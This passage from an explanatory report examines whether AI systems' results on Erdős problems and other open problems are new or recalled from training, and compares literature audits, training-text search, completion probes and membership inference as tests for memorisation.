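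The main problem with all these models is that they are weak. On a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would score about 25 per cent, TypewriterLM scored 28 per cent and talkie 36. A modern model with only 4 billion parameters scored 52. Some of the gap comes from questions about later science, and some from the small amount of old text and the errors in scanning it. If such a model fails to discover relativity, the most likely explanation is that it can't reason well about physics of any period.

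Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of text from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Dijkstra published his algorithm in 1959 and Strassen published his in 1969, so such a model could try to reinvent both without unlearning, provided no later text had leaked into its training data. The current version cannot write a program long enough for either algorithm.

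## The Erdős problems: checking correct answers against the literature

The Erdős problems are a large public list of mathematical problems on which anyone can compare an AI system's answer with earlier work. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who published more than 1,500 papers, posed a huge number of problems, which are scattered across many sources. In 2023, the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched ErdosProblems.com to collect them. Each problem has its own page, with a status such as "open" or "solved" and a comment thread. The site listed 1,105 problems at the end of October 2025, of which 685 were open, according to Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke's chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025).

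AI systems have since answered many of them. Most of these answers don't come from scored program search, because they are proofs rather than programs with a numerical score. A mathematician or a proof checker such as Lean can establish that a proof is correct, but a correct proof may have been published decades ago. The Erdős problems show this more clearly than any of the earlier cases.

### Ten "unsolved" problems with published solutions

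Sawhney had been trying out ChatGPT for literature searches. He entered an Erdős problem, and "it just told me there was a reference", he told Scientific American. He and Sellke, who had recently taken leave from an academic post to work for OpenAI, then used it to find published solutions to nine more problems that the site listed as open.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the solutions were already in the literature and that Weil's post has since disappeared. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to tokenfeed's *an ai disproved a math problem humans sat on for 80 years*.

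GPT-5 gave references to the papers containing these solutions, so the question of whether it had memorised them does not arise. The announcement was mistaken, but the searches were useful because mathematicians had wasted time on problems that others had already solved. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 problems to solved since October, mostly by searching the literature.

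The episode also showed that a problem labelled "open" may already have a published solution. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains that in practice the label means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution and failed to find one.

### 700 problems in a week

Feng and colleagues tested Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. The run lasted from 2 to 9 December 2025. The agent includes a verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, and 212 answers passed this check as potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded them:

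| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Correct, but not for the question Erdős meant | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question, with a solution already in the literature | 9 |
| Correct for the intended question, with no earlier solution found | 4 |

The 50 answers in the third row show that even a correct proof may not solve the problem. The agent had often chosen the wrong meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the site's definitions. In other cases, the site or Erdős had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. A Lean proof of the wrong statement would have the same defect.

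Two of the four new results solve a whole problem, and the others each answer one part of a problem. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the four would merit a research paper by itself and that some are at the level of student exercises. They rate the solution to problem 1051 highest, and it doesn't seem to follow any earlier human argument directly. They later generalised it in a research paper, with help from AI.

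The count of new results peaked at nine. It fell as the team looked further into the literature and the problem statements, then again after outside experts and the public saw the solutions. None of the reductions came from a mathematical error. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, gives the count as five new and eight known, which was correct until February, when the team reclassified one of the new results as known.

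### Rediscovered or remembered?

In five of the nine known cases, Aletheia itself identified the published solution. One of these, problem 333, had briefly drawn attention on social media as solved by GPT-5.2 Pro. Its answer follows from a theorem that Erdős and Donald Newman published in 1977, before Erdős asked the question.

In the other four cases, Aletheia gave a proof and people later found an earlier one. Feng and colleagues call these independent rediscoveries, because they found no sign in the agent's logs that it took the solution directly from the earlier source. The logs don't record what the model learned in training, and the four cases differ a lot in how likely memorisation is.

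Problem 397 concerns the central binomial coefficients

C(m) = (2m)!/(m!)²,

which begin 2, 6, 20, 70. The question is whether only finitely many pairs of sets with no number in common give the same product of these coefficients. Aletheia showed that infinitely many do, because for every k from 3 upwards the following two sets work:

{k, 2k − 2, 8k² − 8k + 2} and {k − 1, 2k, 8k² − 8k + 1}.

For k = 3, they are {3, 4, 50} and {2, 6, 49}. C(50) and C(49) are enormous, but their ratio is only 3.96, so it is enough to check that 20 × 70 × 3.96 and 6 × 924 both equal 5,544.

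GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a Lean system from the company Harmonic, later found the same sets. Someone then noticed that the problem was a variant of one from the 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person on a forum for competition problems had called the test problem "too easy". Solutions to such problems are widely available online, so both systems may have learned the sets in training. But the test was written for schoolchildren to solve in a few hours, and a strong model could probably do that without having seen the answer.

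Problem 659 asks for a set of points in the plane with few different distances overall, but at least three different distances among any four points. Aletheia's solution is essentially one that Adam Sheffer described in a 2014 blog post. Aletheia did not open the post during the run, but the post is old enough to have been in the training data. However, Aletheia can't have copied its whole proof from the post, because the post doesn't rule out one arrangement of four points that a full solution has to exclude, and Aletheia's proof does.

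The evidence against copying is strongest for problem 935, which concerns the repeated prime factors in products of consecutive numbers. Aletheia's construction starts from neighbouring numbers such as 8 and 9, or 288 and 289, whose prime factors all appear at least twice. Wouter van Doorn had posted the same construction on 20 November 2025, in a comment on a different Erdős problem. Aletheia did not open that page, and the comment appeared after the model's knowledge cut-off, so the model can't have learned the construction from that comment. It may still have known the parts, because such pairs are standard and Feng and colleagues consider the argument well known to experts.

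Memorisation is most likely for problem 1089, which is to find how many points in d dimensions guarantee at least n different distances. In the plane, for example, four points guarantee two distances, because at most three points can all be the same distance apart. The answer for large d is roughly d^(n−1)/(n−1)!, and a remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai already contained it. Aletheia never opened that paper, but it mentions the sequel many times in its reasoning. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of "subconscious plagiarism", their term for reproducing knowledge from training without giving credit. Their rule still counts it as an independent rediscovery, so the rule is a weak test of memorisation.

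### How a literature audit works

A literature audit is a search for prior art after an answer has passed the check for correctness. The one by Feng and colleagues had roughly these stages:

1. The auditors establish what Erdős meant to ask. They accepted a correct proof for problem 75 until outside experts explained that Erdős's own wording, which the site had copied accurately, was flawed.
2. They search for earlier solutions, including results that imply the answer without mentioning the problem.
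3. They ask specialists in the field, especially when a proof is correct but its novelty is unclear.
4. If they find an earlier solution, they search the agent's logs to see whether it used that source.
5. They publish the answer and correct its status if readers find something. Readers also pointed out the older methods for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices after AlphaEvolve's result appeared.

Feng and colleagues found it harder to tell whether a solution was already in the literature than whether it was correct. Formal verification in Lean doesn't help with the literature search, because it only checks that a proof establishes a given statement.

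An audit can miss an earlier result because it was published in different terminology. Erdős asked for the smallest number of points that guarantees n distances, while Bannai and Bannai studied the largest set of points with at most s distances. If s = n − 1, the first number is the second plus one, so an answer to one question answers the other. But a search for Erdős's wording could easily miss their paper.

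Other solutions are hidden in papers about something else. A 1947 paper by Marshall Hall gives a counterexample to problem 707 in passing, decades before Erdős posed the problem. Solutions also turn up outside journals, as with the olympiad test and the blog post, and some are never published. Carl Darby, one of two people who first solved problem 591, did not publish his result.

Mathematicians also tend not to write up results they consider minor. Feng and colleagues find it plausible that people had already discovered all the AI solutions that still seem new, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems. They say human mathematicians very rarely publish results that turn out to be redundant in this way. They suspect that AI answers to Erdős problems are so often redundant because the solutions are too simple to have attracted attention if a person had found them.

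A literature search cannot prove that a result is new, because it may have missed an earlier paper. GPT-5.2 Pro produced the argument for problem 728, and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof on 6 January 2026. KoishiChan, a user of the site who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, found none this time. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) therefore describes it as the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution found.

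An audit that checks only for the finished result can miss borrowed methods. Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for the work on problem 728 and is also a member of Feng's team, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human ones. The team thinks it was inspired by work by Carl Pomerance. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the problem as open but minor, and likewise says it was solved with known methods. Problem 281 already had a published solution, so the AI system's result was not new, but its proof was different, which is some evidence that the system did not copy the published one.

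### The public record

Terence Tao started a public wiki that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It has separate categories for solutions produced by AI systems, literature searches, joint work between AI and people, and conversions of known proofs into Lean. It also records whether anyone has found an earlier solution, so an entry can change category after an audit. These distinctions would have prevented the confusion of October 2025, when people mistook the results of a literature search for new proofs.

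The wiki can't be used to calculate a success rate, because its entries depend on what people choose to report. The same problem can also appear more than once, so *From Solvers to Research* counts problems and entries separately within each category. Feng and colleagues' study is a better guide to how often an AI system succeeds, because it covers every problem the team tried. In that study, a system from December 2025 produced four new results from 700 problems, a rate of about 0.6 per cent.

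### Nine problems with Lean proofs

AI systems have become much stronger since then. *Eureka* (2026), which describes a public service for producing Lean proofs, reports that an agent in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus study resolved nine open Erdős problems. A basic loop, in which a language model writes a proof and revises it after Lean checks it, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones.

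This loop is close to scored program search, because Lean code is a program and the checker is its evaluator. The main difference is that a proof either passes or fails, so error messages guide the search instead of a rising score. The claim that the nine results are new still depends on the accuracy of the "open" label and on any later audit.

The label matters less for a famous problem. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI published the disproof with comments by Bloom and two other mathematicians, Noga Alon and Melanie Wood. The problem was 80 years old and specialists had followed it closely, so an overlooked solution in print is far less likely than for problem 397.

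### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of results on open problems across mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems with results, out of about 4,000 the model tried. OpenAI considers 63 per cent of them fully solved and reports special cases for another 27 per cent. Other counts differ, and Palazzolo, in *How OpenAI Beat Math*, reports 722 papers.

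Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the results, but when Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. If a statement didn't match, its proof could be correct but answer a different question from the one intended, as 50 of Aletheia's answers did. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

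The checks for novelty were less clear. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it took advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study and set up procedures for revising the papers and their citations. It also promises better citations in future releases. The statement does not describe a systematic search for earlier solutions. The number of results that were already in print remains unknown, and the three withdrawals and 14 repairs don't show it.

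Outsiders also have little material for tracing where the results came from. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent, so unlike FunSearch's results, these have no long series of scored attempts to examine. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI released the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's logs for an earlier source, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for the remaining results.

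Nine of Aletheia's 13 relevant answers were already known, but that is probably a poor guide to how many results in this release were, because those answers were mostly to obscure problems with easy solutions. The October results include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as the most important in mathematics, and specialists would probably have known if anyone had already solved those. Unnoticed earlier solutions are more likely for the less prominent problems, which make up most of the release.

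### A dispute over unpublished work

A literature audit can't find unpublished work. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its Claude model had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for some 21 hours. Like CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that became the basis of gene editing, the new system has a pattern of repeated DNA next to its genes, but nobody yet knows what it does.

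Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published its findings but had discussed them with Claude while using the model to write code and draft papers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

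Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. It had acknowledged from the start that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, so it claims novelty for the system as a whole. According to its technical report, the first phase of the search ran without human intervention and people directed the later analysis.

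If Mestre's account is right, Claude's find was a rediscovery at best. It would be memorisation only if the team's findings had entered Claude's training data. Anthropic denies that they did, and no public evidence shows otherwise. Anthropic could search the training data for the team's descriptions of the enzymes, but outsiders can't.

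## The tests for memorisation compared

No single test settles whether a model memorised a result. Each one shifts the odds by an amount that depends on how often the same outcome would occur in either case:

odds after the test = odds before × P(observation if memorised) / P(observation if found).

"Found" means the model reached the result by search or reasoning, without recalling it. A factor above 1 favours memorisation, one below 1 favours "found", and one close to 1 barely favours either.

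### An example with invented figures

Suppose a model gives a known construction in 300 of 1,000 independent answers under the problem's usual wording, but in only 5 of 1,000 after obfuscation, which hides the problem's link to the literature. All figures in this example are invented.

To interpret the fall, researchers need to know how often such falls occur with and without memorisation. Suppose they tried the same kind of obfuscation on other problems, and the success rate fell at least tenfold on 60 per cent of those whose answers the model had memorised and 10 per cent of those it could solve without recall. A fall that large then multiplies the odds of memorisation by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If memorisation and search seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds of memorisation are now 6 to 1, a probability of 86 per cent. If memorisation had seemed only 10 per cent likely, it would now be 40 per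 cent likely.

If the success rate had not fallen that far, the factor would have been 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, and the probability of memorisation would have dropped from 50 to 31 per cent. With these figures, a large fall is stronger evidence for memorisation than the lack of one is against it.

The second rate, 10 per cent, is the hardest to estimate. Obfuscation also removes clues that help a model reason, so the success rate may fall even without memorisation. If that happened on 40 per cent of problems, the factor would be only 1.5. The AlphaEvolve study of 67 problems describes its disguised problems one by one and doesn't estimate this rate.

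In the Wikipedia experiment by Cooper and colleagues, the model OLMo 2 completed ten-token endings exactly for 7.54 per cent of passages from its public training text and about 1.84 per cent of newer ones. An exact match therefore multiplies the odds that a passage was in the training text by about 4. Matches on 50-token endings were rarer but much stronger evidence, with rates of 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, a factor of about 18. The true factor for these longer endings is probably higher, because the only match among the newer passages was text the model had in fact been trained on.

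### Searching the training text

The most direct check is to search the model's training text for the result. The search engine Infini-gram makes this practical for very large collections of text. It sorts every position in the collection alphabetically by the text that follows, so it can find any phrase without reading the whole collection.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used infini-gram to trace the answers of OLMo models to their training data. Their tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that occur word for word in that data, keeps those least likely to occur by chance, and lists up to ten training documents that contain each stretch. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds. In one example, a model solved a competition problem, and the line calculating the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 appeared verbatim in its training data. That line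 is only one step of the solution. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer.

Outsiders can't search the training text of Gemini, GPT or Claude models. Among the models in the earlier cases, StarCoder, which the FunSearch team tried in place of Codey, is an exception because the code it was trained on is public. For closed models, outsiders can search web text instead. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made 46 terabytes of text searchable, including web crawls from early 2025. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses ordinary web search to check whether test questions are online. A match makes it plausible that a closed model was trained on the text, but finding no match is weak evidence that it wasn't.

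Exact search also misses paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched part of Olmo 3's training data for tasks equivalent to programming test problems. They found equivalents for every problem in a set of basic Python exercises and for 76 per cent of a set of contest problems. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of these equivalents. Easier contest problems were more likely to have equivalents, so equivalents of open research problems are probably much rarer.

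Renaming a variable can be enough to break an exact match between two pieces of code. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, distinguish four grades of similarity: exact copies, copies with new names, copies with changed statements, and different code that does the same job. Their search tool handles the first two. They exclude the others because such code may draw on many sources rather than a single original. A model that reproduces a method from its training text will often write it as different code, so the source may be untraceable even with full access to that text.

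### Completing a known text

A completion probe gives a model the beginning of a text and checks whether it can supply the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tried this with MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. One problem asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given the first 40 per cent of the wording, which doesn't mention 2²⁴, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question and then the correct answer, 7.

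A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, received the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and completed 54.6 per cent of the problems exactly. Llama 3.1-8B completed 3.8 per cent. Both scored zero on a newer set of problems, which the Qwen model couldn't have seen. The Qwen model's drop from 54.6 per cent to zero is strong evidence that it had seen MATH-500.

The probe is less reliable when little text is left for the model to complete. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tested seven models on problems from a 2026 contest newer than all of them. Given 80 per cent of the wording, the models completed 6.2 per cent of the problems exactly, partly because such problems often end with a stock phrase like "Find m+n". Given 60 per cent or less, they completed none.

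Completion probes can also miss contamination. A model that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further completed only 2.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems in Anand's test. It may still have benefited from what the original model had learned, though Anand notes that the result does not prove this.

A model can also memorise a text that it would almost never write out. Cooper and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to short passages of *The Da Vinci Code*, and counted a passage as memorised if its probability was higher than that of any passage in a newer book by the same author. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of the novel, but only 12.3 per cent of the novel was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Plain sampling can therefore miss memorised answers.

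For scored program search, a completion test would use a published program or list of coordinates. On the 26-circle problem, for example, researchers could show a model the first half of ShinkaEvolve's published program and compare its completion with the actual second half. As a baseline, they would also need to measure how often the model's completions match for similar programs written after its training.

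### Membership inference

Membership inference tries to tell from a model's probabilities whether a particular text was in its training data. Training on a text makes the model give it a higher probability. The simplest score for a text of n tokens is

s = (1/n) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens).

Simple or repetitive text also scores highly, even if the model has never seen it. One refinement corrects for this by comparing the model's score with the size of the text after ordinary file compression.

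A common measure of reliability is the AUC, the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models, using seen and unseen texts with similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates and quality. The compression method, one of the oldest and simplest, had the best average AUC, at 0.68. The better methods averaged 0.59 on Python code and 0.64 on Java, and did well only on specially prepared mathematics exercises, where they reached up to 0.90. Prompts that asked the model to complete a text scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

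If the scores of seen and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC determines how much a given score changes the odds that a text was in the training data. A score one standard deviation above the midpoint between the two averages multiplies those odds by only about 1.9 when the AUC is 0.68, and by about 6 when it is 0.90.

Studies that compare old texts with new ones can be misleading, because differences in date or style affect the scores too. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the seen and unseen texts, the AUC of one method changed by 0.42 on one type of text.

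A stronger method trains many extra models on random halves of the data, so that some have seen a given text and others haven't. It then checks which group the tested model resembles. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used 128 extra models for each test. The AUC still stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions, and success did not correlate with whether the text could be extracted from the model. The method takes too much compute to use on the largest models.

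Even proof that a text was in the training data would not show that the model used it. As *Excess Separability* (2026) explains, a model can memorise a test item without the memory changing its answer.

### Models trained on a known number of copies

In most studies, researchers don't know how often a model saw an answer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, controlled this by training models from scratch. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 problems with solutions, to ordinary web text. For each number of copies, they trained a separate model at each of five sizes.

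Most models trained with a single copy predicted the solutions better than extrapolation suggests they could have after any amount of training on the clean text. But accuracy on the problems stayed close to that of the clean models up to about ten copies, then rose sharply at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero, so the models had memorised the solutions without learning how to solve the problems.

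Success from memory was also sensitive to the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved accuracy for models that had seen up to ten copies, but cut it by a factor of up to 40 for the most contaminated models.

Longer solutions were harder to recite. With 316 copies, the same change in temperature cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45 per cent on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100 per cent on solutions of 400 tokens. A model reciting a text has to choose the right token every time. If its average loss per token stays at E, the probability of reciting T tokens correctly is about

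P(T) = e^(−ET).

With E = 0.01, this probability is 37 per cent for 100 tokens but about 1 in 22,000 for 1,000 tokens. But if the model has trained on enough copies of a solution, the loss can fall so quickly as the text goes on that the model can recite even a very long solution, especially at low temperature.

### Long programs and lists of coordinates

These models had at most 344 million parameters and the test covered only mathematics problems, so applying the results to program search is speculative. The thresholds of 10 and 100 copies may not hold for a model like Gemini, because larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

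Still, the effect of length suggests that long lists of numbers are hard to recall. The 26-circle packing consists of 78 numbers, which take up several hundred tokens at ten decimal places. A model would probably need to see many copies to reproduce them all, particularly if the search samples at a high temperature. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports that models could reconstruct almost nothing from well-known data tables, though it attributes this to a failure of completion tests and does not take it as evidence that the models had never seen the tables.

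However, a model may not need to recall a solution exactly. If it remembered the circles' positions to two decimal places, a standard optimiser could probably recover the remaining digits. The final program would then seem to have found the solution by search, even though the hard part came from memory.

Short programs like FunSearch's are easier to recall in a useful form, because they still work if the model renames the variables or reorders some steps. Common methods also appear in training text far more often than any particular record. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training a model with 7 billion parameters on reworded test problems could improve its results even on other problems from the same test. The small models, by contrast, could not use what they had memorised once the wording changed. A short program is therefore more likely to come from a remembered method than a long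 list of coordinates is to come from a remembered answer.

### The tests side by side

The last column of this table refers to the four things a model may have memorised: the finished answer, the method, the target value and the building blocks.

| Test | Main case | What it detects | What it misses | Can outsiders run it? | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the record | FunSearch | Results better than any known one | Overlooked prior art, old methods | Yes, if the result is public | Answer, target value |
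| Equivalence up to symmetry | 4 × 4 matrices | Known solutions in another form | Independent rediscovery of the same solution | Yes, if the solution is public | Answer |
| Obfuscation | AlphaEvolve on 67 problems | Reliance on recognising the problem | Recognition from the scoring code | Yes, with access to the model | Answer, method, target value |
| Reading the logs | 26 circles | Copying from prompts or web pages | Anything recalled from training | Only if the logs are public | All four, if visible in the text |
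| Checking correctness | GPU kernels | False records | The origin of correct results | Yes, if the code is public | None |
| Plain sampling | Search compared with sampling | Answers that need no feedback | Memories the prompt doesn't trigger | Yes, with access to the model | Answer, method |
| Altered or invented targets | Scientific equations | Reliance on the published form | Known methods and terms | Yes | Answer |
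| Unlearning | Known algorithms | Whether the model can manage without the knowledge | Leftover knowledge, damage to other skills | Only with the model's parameters | Answer, method |
| Early cut-off dates | Later papers, old text | Results the model can't have read | Leaks of later text | Yes, if the date is reliable | Answer, method, target value |
| Literature audit | Erdős problems | Prior art | Unpublished or differently worded results | Yes | Answer, sometimes method |
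| Training-text search | OLMo models | Exact copies | Paraphrases, whether the model used the text | Only with open data | Answer, target value |
| Completion probe | MATH-500 | Text the model can recite | Knowledge it can't recite | Yes, with access to the model | Answer, published code |
| Membership inference | OLMo 2 | Weak signs that the model saw a text | Most code, whether the model used the text | Only with token probabilities | Whatever the text contains |

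### Where the cases agree and differ

The cases agree most on whether the models had memorised finished answers. The records set by FunSearch and AlphaEvolve and the failure of plain sampling on the GPU kernel are all evidence that they hadn't, but the models could still have remembered a method. Unlearning and early training cut-off dates can test for remembered methods more directly, but researchers have mostly tried them on small or weak models.

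The effect of hiding a problem's identity varies much more. AlphaEvolve solved the disguised block-stacking puzzle almost at once, but in other experiments, hiding the scientific context of invented equations and blocking the names of algorithms both lowered success. These results are compatible because each experiment removed something different, and the disguised puzzle, for example, kept its scoring code.

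Failure is also hard to interpret, as it was with the Nikodym sets and the unlearned algorithms. In both cases, researchers learned more by repeating the test with a hint.

### Tests that cover each other's gaps

Obfuscation and altered targets work well together because obfuscation keeps the answer the same, while altering the target changes it. If a model solves the original problem but fails both the obfuscated and altered versions, it probably remembered the answer. If it fails only the obfuscated version, it more likely recognised the type of problem and applied a known method. Both versions should be about as hard as the original.

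How convincing a new record is depends on how thorough the literature audit was. If the audit finds an older result, a training-text search can show that the result was in the model's training text, and a completion probe can show that the model can reproduce it. For a closed model, a web search and the training cut-off date are weaker substitutes for the training-text search.

Reading the logs and plain sampling also complement each other. If sampling from the prompt used just before a breakthrough often succeeds, researchers can check the logs for what had just been added to that prompt, then remove each item in turn to see which one mattered.

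Researchers can multiply the factors from several tests only if the tests don't share a weakness. A completion probe and plain sampling may both miss memorisation because neither prompt triggers recall, so a second negative result adds little evidence. A literature audit fails for different reasons, such as unfamiliar terminology, so it is more useful to combine it with either test than to combine those two with each other.

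The largest remaining gap is in detecting when a closed model has used a method it memorised. Outsiders can't search the training text or make the model unlearn the method, and a known method can produce a record result without leaving a trace in the logs. The company that trained the model could run both the search and the unlearning test.
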